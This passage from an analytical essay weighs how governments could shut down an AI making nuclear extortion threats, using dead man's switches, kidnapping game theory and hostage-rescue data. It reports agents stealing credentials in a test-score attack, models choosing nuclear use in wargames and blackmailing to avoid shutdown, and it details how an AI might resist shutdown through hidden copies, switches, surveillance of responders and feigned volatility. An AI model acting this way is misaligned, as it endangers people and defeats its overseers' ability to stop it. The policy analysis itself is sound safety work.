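The players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military command, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolation was sensible in their scenario because the attack had already happened and more might follow. Isolation is harder to call a no-regret measure when an AI has made a nuclear threat but not yet carried it out. If the AI was also running elsewhere, it could respond to the isolation of one suspected data centre before anyone found the other sites.

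Many players doubted that the United States could cope with such an attack at all. They wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from the AI companies, and to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. They also wanted a response plan prepared in advance and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency.

The exercise is weak evidence of how long attribution would take, because RAND fixed the gap at a week and the players had no real evidence to examine. It is better evidence of how experienced people would want to use an attribution. Coincidentally, OpenAI also took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it.

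### Three threats against the clock

How quickly the authorities need to act depends on what the AI has to do to carry out its threat. The comparison below uses three invented threats, and all the times the AI would need are assumptions.

In the first case, the AI can cause the harm by sending an electronic message, which takes one second. In the second, it sends an equally quick order to an accomplice, who then needs six hours to reach a nuclear device and set it off. In the third, it has to feed false evidence to two governments for three days before either would attack.

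We assume that the AI notices the halt or the withdrawal as soon as it begins and immediately starts to carry out its threat. For the last column, we assume instead that the AI starts carrying out its threat before anyone knows which AI it is, and that identifying it takes four days, as it did after Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Threat | Halt in 35 seconds | Withdrawal in 90 minutes | Attribution in four days |
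|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| An order to an accomplice | Too late to stop the order; almost 6 hours left to find the accomplice | Too late to stop the order; 4.5 hours left to find the accomplice | Too late |
| Three days of deception | In time | In time | Too late by a day |

If the withdrawal took four and a half hours, as Fable's may have done, police would have only an hour and a half left to find the accomplice. The other results would not change.

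The AI finishes its part in one second, so the accomplice's slowness gives the police more time but leaves no more time for a shutdown. If the accomplice needed something more from the AI, such as a code on arrival, either a halt or a withdrawal would stop the AI from sending it. An AI that copied its weights to another site before acting would also usually need much longer than a second.

Deception is the easiest of the three threats to interrupt, and a government would have several hours to authorise the shutdown. But the longer it took to identify the source of the deception, the more false beliefs would need correcting afterwards.

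The results for the single message are pessimistic, because some instances might stop well before the 35 seconds were up without noticing the halt, and so would have had no reason to hurry.

The chance that at least one instance will notice the halt rises with the number running. Suppose each instance has a 1% chance of noticing the halt and sending the message before it stops, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* instances succeeds is then 0.99ⁿ. This is 99% for one instance, about 37% for 100, and less than 0.1% for the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Real instances on the same computers would probably not be independent, since a halt that was well hidden from one might be well hidden from all. But a halt that works reliably on a single agent may still be too slow for a large group.

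### Whether the AI could watch the preparations

The analysis so far assumes that the authorities can prepare in secret. If an AI could read their messages, it might learn of the planned shutdown as early as the first meeting and have weeks to act while they investigated. Players in one of the RAND runs thought that the AI in their scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they wanted a trusted way to communicate without those networks.

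The agents in July got some of this access in a real attack. They had a working credential for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform by the evening of 11 July, nearly two days before the company cut them off. On 19 July, after OpenAI's alert but before its first attempt to stop the tests, agents obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. These agents were pursuing a test score, but an extortionist with the same access could have searched for discussion of a shutdown.

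An AI could also learn from the news that somebody is investigating. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI began to stop the tests. The announcement was reasonable because users needed to protect their accounts, but in an extortion case it would have alerted the AI.

Officials could meet in person, carry documents by hand and tell as few people as possible. These precautions would make the shutdown take longer overall, but as long as the deadline allows it, the total time matters less than the exposed time, when the AI could detect the plan and act. Companies at different sites could agree in advance on the exact moment to act, so that nobody would have to send a signal on the day.

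Investigators would find it harder to hide their search. They would have to look through account records and examine computers, and an AI with access to the same systems might see them. They could work from copies of the records on separate machines, but the AI might see the copies being made. Secrecy is therefore more realistic against an AI that has taken over a few accounts than against one as widespread as the AI in RAND's scenario.

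### Whether a demand would give the AI away

An AI that threatens a city alerts the authorities to its existence when they read the message, which could save them a long search. Without such a message, an AI's intrusion can go unnoticed. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe how Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and discovered that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed.

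But investigators might not be able to tell from the message which AI sent it. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions to study and still could not name the model three days after stopping the attack. A short written demand would give investigators much less evidence, unless the AI wrote it through a service whose operator could search its records.

But extortion usually takes more than one message. The AI has to find out whether the government has agreed, and it may have to prove that its threat is real or arrange a payment. Each exchange gives investigators another chance to trace the AI. The government could also gain time by prolonging the negotiations, as long as the AI believed they were serious.

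The AI would still choose when to reveal itself, so it could finish its preparations first. If it then gave the government two days to comply and attribution took four days, as it did in July, the deadline would pass before anyone knew which AI to shut down.

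## Threats set to go off when the AI falls silent

Even a shutdown that took the AI completely by surprise could cause a nuclear explosion if the weapon was set to go off when the AI stopped. Premise 4 would then be false. This arrangement is called a dead man's switch. The AI sends a signal at regular intervals, and the weapon goes off if none arrives within a set time, whether somebody has shut the AI down or only isolated it. The name comes from safety devices such as the control that stops a train if the driver collapses. An extortionist's switch instead causes harm when the operator is lost.

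Shutting down the AI does not stop a timer that detonates the weapon at a set time, a tamper trigger that detonates it when somebody disturbs it, or an accomplice with standing orders to act on a date or after some event. The shutdown itself causes the explosion only if there is a dead man's switch or the AI has told an accomplice to act when its messages stop.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest real example is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. The Soviet Union built it so that its missiles could still retaliate if an American attack killed the country's leaders.

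Losing contact with those leaders was one of several conditions for a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for such an order and authorised a reserve command post to issue one. The reserve post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

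Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors first had to detect signs of explosions, so a telephone failure in Moscow could not have started a war by itself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system would then check for working communication links to the General Staff. If it found any, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it would switch itself off. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

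Podvig says it is unknown how much the officers in the bunker could decide for themselves. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which the government would have switched on in a crisis after warning its adversary. The warning mattered because an attacker who didn't know about the system would not be deterred by it. But the same documents show that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way.

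Former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about whether the Soviet Union built a fully automatic launch system. A Pentagon contractor interviewed many of them around the end of the Cold War, and the National Security Archive published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that would launch every missile automatically. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that the Soviet Union had designed such a system but rejected it on Korobushin's advice. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership, which would fit a system with or without officers in a bunker. It lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to accidental nuclear war. Perimeter,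 the system known as Dead Hand, apparently still exists. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* cites a Russian news agency's report in which a retired missile-forces general said that it had been modernised.

Podvig reports that Soviet engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. An AI with one hidden weapon could hardly make its own switch that safe. It would have no nationwide network of sensors to confirm an attack, so the switch would probably have to rely on the AI's silence alone, which could have many innocent causes.

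### The bomb at Harvey's casino

John Birges, the gambler behind the bomb at Harvey's casino in August 1980, gave it a timer and tamper triggers but no dead man's switch. *A Thousand Pounds of Dynamite* (Higginbotham, 2014) reconstructs the case.

A casino supervisor found the bomb at about 5:30 on a Tuesday morning. The letter beside it gave the owner, Harvey Gross, 24 hours to pay, with no extension. In return, Birges offered only instructions for moving the bomb somewhere it could explode harmlessly. As the letter warned, even he could not turn it off. Gross refused to pay after FBI agents told him that moving the bomb would take at least four people, who would all die if the instructions were wrong.

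The FBI tried to catch the extortionists at the ransom drop that night. An agent with a submachine gun hid in a helicopter carrying bags of cut newsprint, but the pilot searched the wrong area for more than an hour and never found the landing place. If the plan had worked, Birges would have been in custody about fifteen hours before the explosion, but his arrest would not have made the bomb any less dangerous.

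An arrest might still have helped by giving the FBI someone to question. The head of the bomb squad had felt fairly comfortable for the first day, because no sensible extortionist would destroy his target before being paid. After the deadline passed, he thought the bomb could go off at any moment. In fact, the timer had at least three more days to run. Birges could have told agents this, but they would have had to decide whether to believe him.

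On Wednesday morning, one of Birges's sons telephoned and said to flip a particular switch on the bomb. Birges knew that the switch did nothing and wanted to gain time. The experts ignored the call because hoaxers had been ringing all day with advice. That afternoon, they tried to disable the bomb from a distance, knowing that their X-rays had not shown everything inside. It exploded at 3:46. Five minutes later, somebody called the sheriff's office and offered to arrange another ransom exchange.

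Nobody was hurt, because police had evacuated the casino and closed off the area within a quarter mile. Clifton reports in the Reno Gazette Journal that the search for the bombers then lasted nearly a year. Accepting the explosion was reasonable when the target was one empty building. If the threat were a nuclear weapon in a city, officials would have to move far more people and might not know where the bomb was.

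### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

An extortionist might want a dead man's switch even if it never went off, because it could persuade officials that shutdown was too dangerous to try. The best evidence on how people respond to automated nuclear threats comes from the survey experiments on Russia and Estonia. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) gives the full design and results.

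The researchers ran three studies, with 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, with no mention of nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read an explicit nuclear threat and answered again. Each member of the public read either the human-controlled or the automated version of this threat, while the members of parliament read both in random order.

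In the first study, automation made the threat more believable, and 20% of participants who read about the automated system strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. But the description of that system stressed that a computer would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. When the second study removed that wording, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

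Members of parliament put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% whichever version they read, but automation made them slightly more willing to back down, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians might find backing down easier to justify if they could point to an unprecedented launch system.

Making the threat explicit affected the public more than automating it did. In the first study, 35% thought a nuclear strike was more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat of either type. An AI might therefore gain more from a clear demand than from a complicated mechanism.

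The experiment also made the threat easier to believe than an AI's would be. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on, which no agency would do for an AI. The automated system in the survey also attacked when NATO intervened, whereas a dead man's switch goes off when the extortionist is killed or shut down. The results suggest that officials would take a confirmed switch seriously, but they are weak evidence that they would believe in an unconfirmed one.

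### Choosing the time limit

An AI that used a dead man's switch would have to decide how long it could be silent before the switch set off the weapon. Computers crash, networks fail and companies suspend accounts, so a short limit could set off the weapon when nobody had tried to shut the AI down, and the AI would lose its leverage and gain nothing. A longer limit would make accidents rarer but give the authorities more time to find the weapon after a shutdown.

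The table illustrates the trade-off with invented interruption rates. If interruptions longer than the limit occur at random and average *r* a month, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e⁻ʳ.

| Time limit | Assumed interruptions longer than the limit | Chance of an accidental explosion in a given month | Longest time left after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 a year | 57% | One hour |
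| One day | 1 a year | 8% | One day |
| One week | 1 every 20 years | 0.4% | One week |

If the weapon were set to go off after one hour of silence from the AI, it would probably go off by accident within a month. A week-long limit would be far safer for the AI, but it could give authorities time to find the weapon. The FBI needed only three days to find David Dale and recover his uranium.

Long interruptions may be more common than the table assumes. Afghanistan was offline for 48 hours in 2025, and most of Egypt was offline for more than five days in 2011. In June 2026, a dispute unrelated to extortion would have silenced an AI that depended on Fable for almost three weeks, long enough to set off even the switch with a one-week limit.

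However, some risk of an accident might help the AI. Schwartz and Horowitz draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. A switch that might go off by accident would put similar pressure on a government to settle quickly. If the crisis lasted only two days, the one-hour limit would carry about a 5% risk of an accident, which a reckless extortionist might accept. Officials who believed in that limit would have at most an hour after a shutdown to find the weapon, so they would probably not attempt a shutdown.

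Officials would feel less pressure to give in if they feared that an interruption could set off the weapon even after they did so, before the AI had cancelled the switch.

### When several copies send the signal

An AI could reduce the risk of accidents by running several copies and letting a signal from any one of them keep the weapon from going off. Suppose there are three copies and the weapon goes off after a day without a signal. On the figures above, each copy has an 8% chance of a day-long interruption in a given month. If their interruptions are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same month is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. The chance of an accident is even lower, because the interruptions would also have to overlap for a full day.

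Real copies would often fail together. They might share a software fault or depend on the same company, as every user of Fable did in June. The receiver could also lose its connection, and then the number of copies still sending would make no difference.

Under this arrangement, a partial shutdown would not set off the weapon. If the authorities stopped two of the three copies, the third would keep sending the signal. They could then look for the weapon before the time limit started to run, though they would still face whatever the remaining copy could do. Stopping the last copy would start the time limit, and officials who didn't know how many copies existed would not know which one was the last.

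The AI could instead set the weapon to go off if any single copy fell silent. Even a partial shutdown would then be dangerous, but the chance of an accidental explosion would rise to 1 − 0.92³, or about 22% a month. An AI that wanted concessions would have good reason not to set the weapon this way, though it might still claim that it had.

### Telling a real switch from a claimed one

Errors in an extortionist's message don't prove that the weapon is fake. In the Harvey's letter, Birges claimed that his bomb held 1,000 pounds of TNT and gave its sensitivity to movement on the Richter scale, which he misspelt. The bomb squad measured the bomb and concluded that it was too small to hold that much TNT, and an FBI agent thought the Richter claim ridiculous. But X-rays confirmed other details in the letter and revealed dangers that Birges had left out. He had exaggerated some things and lied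 about the deadline, but the bomb did contain nearly 1,000 pounds of dynamite.

Technicians at Harvey's could examine the bomb itself, but officials facing an AI might have only its threat and the records on its computers. They could look for a message that the AI sent regularly to an unexplained destination, but ordinary software also sends regular messages, so finding one would not prove much. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that intercepted communications or human sources could help verify a government's claim to have automated its weapons. For an AI, the best human source would probably be an accomplice who had handled the weapon.

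Past interruptions offer a better test. Suppose an AI claims that on 1 March it armed a switch that will set off a weapon if the AI sends no signal for 12 hours, but its cloud provider's records show it was offline for 20 hours on 5 March. If nothing exploded, the switch either doesn't exist or doesn't work as described. The AI could answer that another copy of it kept sending the signal. Investigators would then have to account for that copy, but they would also know to look for it.

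Even if the AI's claim were true, the AI would have trouble proving it. It could show that it had nuclear material by sending a sample, as Dale did. But to show that a bomb would go off if it fell silent, it would have to reveal something about how it was connected to the bomb, which might help the authorities find or disable the weapon. Setting off the bomb would prove the claim but leave the AI with nothing to bargain with, unless it had another bomb.

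Officials would often have to act without knowing whether a shutdown would set off a weapon. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that it would, and a 10% chance that the AI would carry out another threat if left running. If the damage would be the same either way, they should shut the AI down. If evidence from an accomplice raised the first figure to 30%, they should leave it running while they searched. However, officials would be guessing at both figures, and the same AI may have made both threats.

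### Whether to fake the signal

If a switch is real, the authorities might hope to shut down the AI and send the signal themselves. They would need to know which of the AI's many messages was the signal, where it went and whether its content changed each time, in which case a recording of an earlier signal might be useless. They would also have to identify every other signal the AI was sending, because faking one correctly would not stop a second switch from going off.

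They could not safely test their forged signal. If they sent it while the AI was still sending the real one, the weapon would not go off whether or not the forgery worked. If they stopped the real signal first, they would discover a failed forgery only when the time limit ran out and the weapon went off. Faking the signal is therefore a poor plan to rely on, though worth trying if the real signal had already stopped and nobody could restore it.

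Keeping the real signal going would be safer. Officials could cut all of the AI's connections except the one that carried the signal, and watch that one closely. This would prevent most of what the AI could do over a network, but it would leave open the channel most likely to reach the weapon. If the AI could also use that channel to order an immediate explosion, officials would have avoided setting off the dead man's switch, but the AI could still detonate the weapon.

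If the time limit is long, responders who discover a switch only after shutting down the AI may also be able to turn the AI back on before the limit runs out. They would need its memory and credentials intact, so a shutdown that erased them could destroy the only means of sending the signal. Restarting the AI would also restore its ability to make threats, and it might now know that they had tried to stop it.

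## Whether an attempted shutdown would provoke the AI into acting

An AI with no dead man's switch might still set off a weapon because it saw the shutdown coming. Premise 4 therefore also depends on what the AI would choose to do during the exposed time. It might have less reason to attack than officials would fear, because an explosion would not usually save it.

### Using a weapon before losing it

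Strategists say a nuclear state under attack faces a "use it or lose it" choice. If its leaders expect an enemy to destroy their missiles within the hour, they may fire them first. An AI that expects to be shut down within a minute is in a similar position, because it will soon be unable to carry out its threat.

The comparison is incomplete, however, because a state that fires early may destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons, while an AI that detonates a bomb in a city still gets shut down. An approaching shutdown removes the AI's reason to hold back, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to detonate the bomb.

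Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished a threat from its execution. People often threaten to do things that they would have no incentive to do, either before or after the other side refuses. If the threat wins the concession, nobody has to carry it out. One of his examples is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. If the householder refuses, the man will not get the money by stabbing himself.

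An AI would therefore need another reason to act. It might want the destruction for its own sake, or expect the explosion to interrupt the shutdown. It might have committed in advance to responding, or think that a copy of it would benefit later.

The AI might also act by mistake. Sethi (2012) quotes a passage in which Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether such fears could reinforce each other even when both sides calculated rationally.

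An AI that lost its connection for two minutes might not know whether a router had failed or a shutdown had begun. Officials who realised that any ordinary fault could provoke the AI might hurry to shut it down, and an AI that knew they were hurrying would have more reason to interpret a fault as a shutdown. But attacking first would protect the AI only if the attack disabled the people shutting it down, so the pressure to act first is greatest when the AI could do that.

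### Selten's model of kidnapping

Like a nuclear extortionist who carries out a threat, a kidnapper who kills the hostage loses his leverage. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) analyses this problem as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's game in full and extends it.

The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom *M*, and the family offers an amount *C*, which may be less. A low offer may make him kill the hostage in anger. The chance of this is

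*a*(1 − *C*/*M*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how volatile he is. If the family offers the full ransom, the chance is zero, and if it offers nothing, the chance is *a*. A kidnapper who keeps his temper then chooses between taking the money and killing the hostage. Finally, the police catch him with probability *q*, whatever he chose, and return any ransom to the family.

A kidnapper who keeps his temper never kills in this game. Killing brings him no money, it has a cost for him even if he escapes, and if the police catch him his punishment is at least as bad as it would have been for kidnapping alone. His income depends entirely on the chance that he will lose his temper. If *W* is the family's loss from the hostage's death, expressed in money, the most profitable ransom to demand is

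*M* = *aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)).

The family pays this in full and the hostage lives. If *a* were zero, the family would know that he would never kill, so they would pay nothing.

A higher chance of capture has two effects. The table assumes that *a* is 0.5, that the family's loss would be $3 million, and that capture after releasing the hostage is as bad for the kidnapper as losing $2 million.

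| Chance of capture | Most profitable ransom | Kidnapper's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.25 million | $600,000 |
| 40% | $1.67 million | $200,000 |
| 60% | $2.5 million | −$200,000, so he does not kidnap anyone |

Better policing makes kidnapping less worthwhile, but it also raises the ransom in the cases that still occur, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so will pay more. Likewise, a government confident of shutting down an AI might agree to larger payments because it expected to recover them. The effect would be weaker for concessions the government could not reverse, such as publishing a secret.

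Iqbal and his co-authors assume that the chance of capture depends on what the kidnapper does. They recommend spending extra police resources on catching kidnappers who kill their hostages, since this discourages both kidnapping and killing without making the family more willing to pay. If police were more likely to catch a kidnapper who released the hostage, killing the hostage could become the rational choice.

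An AI could be in that position if an explosion would disrupt the search for it. Suppose it faces a 90% chance of shutdown if it gives up and a 30% chance if it attacks. Suppose also that it values shutdown at −10, a concession at 1, and carrying out the attack and surviving at −1. Giving up then has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10, or −8.9, and attacking has an expected value of −0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −3.7, so attacking is much better for the AI.

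If an AI expects officials to erase it whatever it does, the prospect of shutdown gives it no reason to back down. A human kidnapper who expects to be caught still has a reason to spare the hostage, because murder carries a longer sentence. The government could give the AI a similar incentive by promising to isolate it and preserve its weights if it backed down, but the AI would have to value that outcome and believe the promise.

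### What happened in hostage rescues

In Selten's game, the police act only after the kidnapper has decided what to do with the hostage. Officials shutting down an AI would act while it could still carry out its threat, which is more like a rescue attempt.

*Numbered Lives* (Jenkins, Johnson and Ronfeldt, 1977) examined 77 international hostage episodes for the RAND Corporation. Its best-known finding is that 79% of the hostages who died were killed during a rescue. Brian Jenkins, the lead researcher, explains in The Hill's *A grim choice* that this is a share of the deaths, not of all hostages. If 100 people were taken hostage and ten died, about eight of the ten would have died in rescues. Jenkins told PBS that hostages also die while resisting abduction or trying to escape, so the remaining 21% were not all executed.

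Newer figures look almost like the reverse. Security Praxis summarises a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which counted 1,483 Western kidnapping victims. Captors executed 110 of them, 11 died in captivity and 12 died during rescues. Executions made up 83% of these deaths and rescues 9%. Part of the difference may come from the cases studied, but Jenkins also thinks rescuers have become more capable and jihadist captors are more willing to kill than earlier hostage-takers were. JIJ (2026) counted 33 executions among the hostages taken from Israel.

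Jenkins also compares the danger of a rescue with the danger of leaving hostages where they are. American, British and other forces attempted 20 rescues between 2001 and late 2014. They rescued 30 hostages, and nine others died, a death rate of 23%. Over the same period, jihadist groups held 11 Americans who were neither ransomed nor rescued. Their captors murdered six, and a seventh was missing and presumed dead. Counting all seven, the death rate was 64%.

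A rescue looks much safer than waiting on those figures, but the numbers are small and the two groups differ, because commanders attempt a rescue when they know where the hostages are and think they have a reasonable chance. The 23% death rate in rescues also includes people hit in crossfire, so the share whom captors killed because they saw rescuers coming must be lower, unless some deaths went uncounted.

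Captors do sometimes kill hostages when they detect a rescue attempt. In December 2014, American forces tried to rescue the photojournalist Luke Somers from al Qaeda's affiliate in Yemen. One of the captors reportedly spotted the team approaching, and the captors had time to kill both Somers and Pierre Korki, a South African held with him. Korki's negotiators believed they had already agreed on a ransom for his release.

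Captors like these may hate their hostages' government or want to deny it a success, and an AI may have neither motive. Whether captors can escape also matters. In an article on the history of terrorist kidnapping, Jenkins notes that kidnappers whose whereabouts were unknown could kill their hostages and disappear, but hostage-takers surrounded by police could not. An AI would be like the surrounded hostage-takers if officials had located every copy of it, but if it had a hidden copy, it might expect part of itself to get away.

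### A rule for deciding

Officials considering a shutdown could make the same comparison as Jenkins. Let *s* be the chance that the shutdown succeeds in time, *r* the chance that a failed attempt provokes the AI into carrying out its threat, and *d* the chance that a successful shutdown sets off the weapon automatically. The risk of attempting a shutdown is

(1 − *s*)*r* + *sd*.

Suppose a shutdown attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding (*s* = 0.9), a failed attempt has a 50% chance of provoking the AI into attacking (*r* = 0.5), and a successful one has a 5% chance of setting off an automatic explosion (*d* = 0.05). The risk from failure is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and the risk from success is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, for a total of 9.5%. Officials should therefore attempt the shutdown if they think the AI is 20% likely to attack when left alone, but wait if they think the chance is 5%. A fuller calculation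 would add the risk that remains after an attempt fails without provoking the AI.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input changed | Risk of attempting |
|---|---|
| Shutdown succeeds half the time (*s* = 0.5) | 27.5% |
| Shutdown almost always succeeds (*s* = 0.99) | 5.5% |
| Failure never provokes the AI (*r* = 0) | 4.5% |
| Failure always provokes it (*r* = 1) | 14.5% |
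| No automatic trigger (*d* = 0) | 5% |
| An automatic trigger is fairly likely (*d* = 0.3) | 32% |

The chance of an automatic trigger matters most here. Each percentage point added to *d* raises the total risk by 0.9 points, while a point added to *r* raises it by only 0.1. Evidence about a switch would therefore help officials more than debate about the AI's temperament. Provocation becomes important when the shutdown is unreliable. If *s* were 0.5, changing *r* from zero to one would raise the risk from 2.5% to 52.5%.

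If the weapon is more likely to explode after a successful shutdown than after a failed one, making the shutdown more reliable makes an explosion more likely. Officials who believe that shutting down the AI would trigger a dead man's switch should therefore look for the weapon before improving their plan to stop the AI.

Waiting may be worthwhile if it gives investigators time to find more of the AI's computers. Raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the risk from 9.5% to about 5.5%, so waiting would be justified if the chance of the AI attacking in the meantime were below about 4%.

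A government could also give in, but the AI might then ask for more. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes how kidnappers did this in Brazil. In 1969 the government freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the kidnapped American ambassador. In June 1970 kidnappers seized the German ambassador, and the government freed 40. That December they took the Swiss ambassador, and the government eventually freed 70. In Argentina, where companies paid, ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

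Suppose each concession does 1% as much damage as the explosion would, and each round of bargaining carries a 1% risk that the AI attacks anyway. With a 50% chance of another demand after each concession, the expected loss from giving in every time is about 4% of the damage from an explosion. With a 90% chance, it is about 18%. The expected loss from shutdown is 9.5%, so shutdown becomes the better choice once the chance of another demand passes roughly 80%.

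These figures assume that the threat is real, and almost every nuclear threat so far has been a hoax. If the threat had only a 2% chance of being real, the risk of attempting a shutdown would fall from 9.5% to 0.19%. The risk of waiting would fall in the same proportion, so the choice between the two would stay the same. But a concession would do the same harm whether or not the weapon existed. If that harm equalled 1% of the damage from the weapon, it would now be about five times the risk from attempting a shutdown. A likely bluff therefore weakens the case for conceding, but it favours shutdown only if the shutdown itself does little harm, which would not be true of cutting off a whole country's internet.

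### Where an AI may differ from a kidnapper

Selten's kidnapper dislikes being caught, but an AI might not mind being shut down, or might mind only because the shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. Such an AI would be less likely to panic while it was exposed, but also harder to deter.

An AI with copies running elsewhere might accept the loss of one instance, which could make a shutdown less likely to provoke it. But copies could also give it a reason to carry out a threat that had already failed. Schelling notes that a threatener may act to protect its reputation, because fulfilling one threat makes the next more believable. This reason would apply to an AI facing shutdown only if a copy might survive to make another threat. The copy would also need access to a second weapon, or at least the ability to persuade people that it had one.

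An AI might also be better than a person at committing itself to a threat. Schelling explains that a threatener can gain from giving up the freedom to back down, as when a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other driver has to avoid the crash. A person who promises revenge can lose his nerve, but an AI could perhaps run a separate program that would act on any sign of shutdown, even if the model later backed down. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, such a program would deter only people who knew about it, but it could cause an explosion even if it were hidden.

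Under Selten's formula, an entirely calculating kidnapper would get no ransom, so a kidnapper benefits from seeming volatile. An AI could also send erratic messages to seem volatile, and officials would have trouble telling whether it was pretending or malfunctioning.

### How models have behaved in tests

One model used that strategy in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Gemini wrote in its private reasoning, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

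Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced what it intended to do, but the announcement could be false. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

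In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. AI Frontiers described this widely reported figure as models reaching for the nuclear trigger. Claude actually used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini clearly chose all-out nuclear war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, which Payne attributes to simulated accidents in his main text but describes as the model's choice in some footnotes.

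The effect of deadlines is the most relevant finding for a shutdown. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the last turn before it would have lost. An official who had watched only the first 18 turns would have greatly underestimated *r*. The results also suggest that telling an AI to surrender by noon or be turned off could be more dangerous than giving no warning.

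The models could choose from eight concessions, starting with a minimal one, but none ever made any, even when losing. Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

These games are a weak guide to the value of *r* in a real crisis. Payne told the models to act as national leaders with nuclear arsenals, and nobody threatened to shut down the models themselves. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. All three models are now much less capable than the strongest available, and 21 games is a small sample.

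Anthropic's blackmail tests from June 2025 came closer to the situation of an AI facing shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a variation of the test, it did so in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

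Most of these runs tested whether a model would make a threat, not whether it would carry out a threat that had failed. In a more extreme version, models could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die, and many did. The researchers had designed the situations to leave few other options. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in the test. This is encouraging, though models trained after the test became famous may recognise it.

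### Whether a policy of always shutting down would deter threats

A government could announce in advance that it would shut down any AI that made a nuclear threat, whatever the AI demanded. Schelling's analysis gives this some support. A threat cannot deter someone who has already committed to a course of action, so a potential extortionist has less reason to make one. He mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening the driver.

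Research on kidnapping also supports stopping the perpetrators. Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and destroying their organisations has reduced kidnapping more than anything else. The evidence on refusing concessions is more mixed. A 2016 study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations between 2001 and 2013 led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. But Loertscher and Milton found little sign that kidnappers chose victims by nationality, and a later study of 1,185 Western hostages found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

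Refusing concessions may also put existing hostages in more danger. According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that Americans were more than twice as likely as the average Western hostage to die or remain in captivity. Jenkins thinks the groups' hostility to the United States explains part of the difference.

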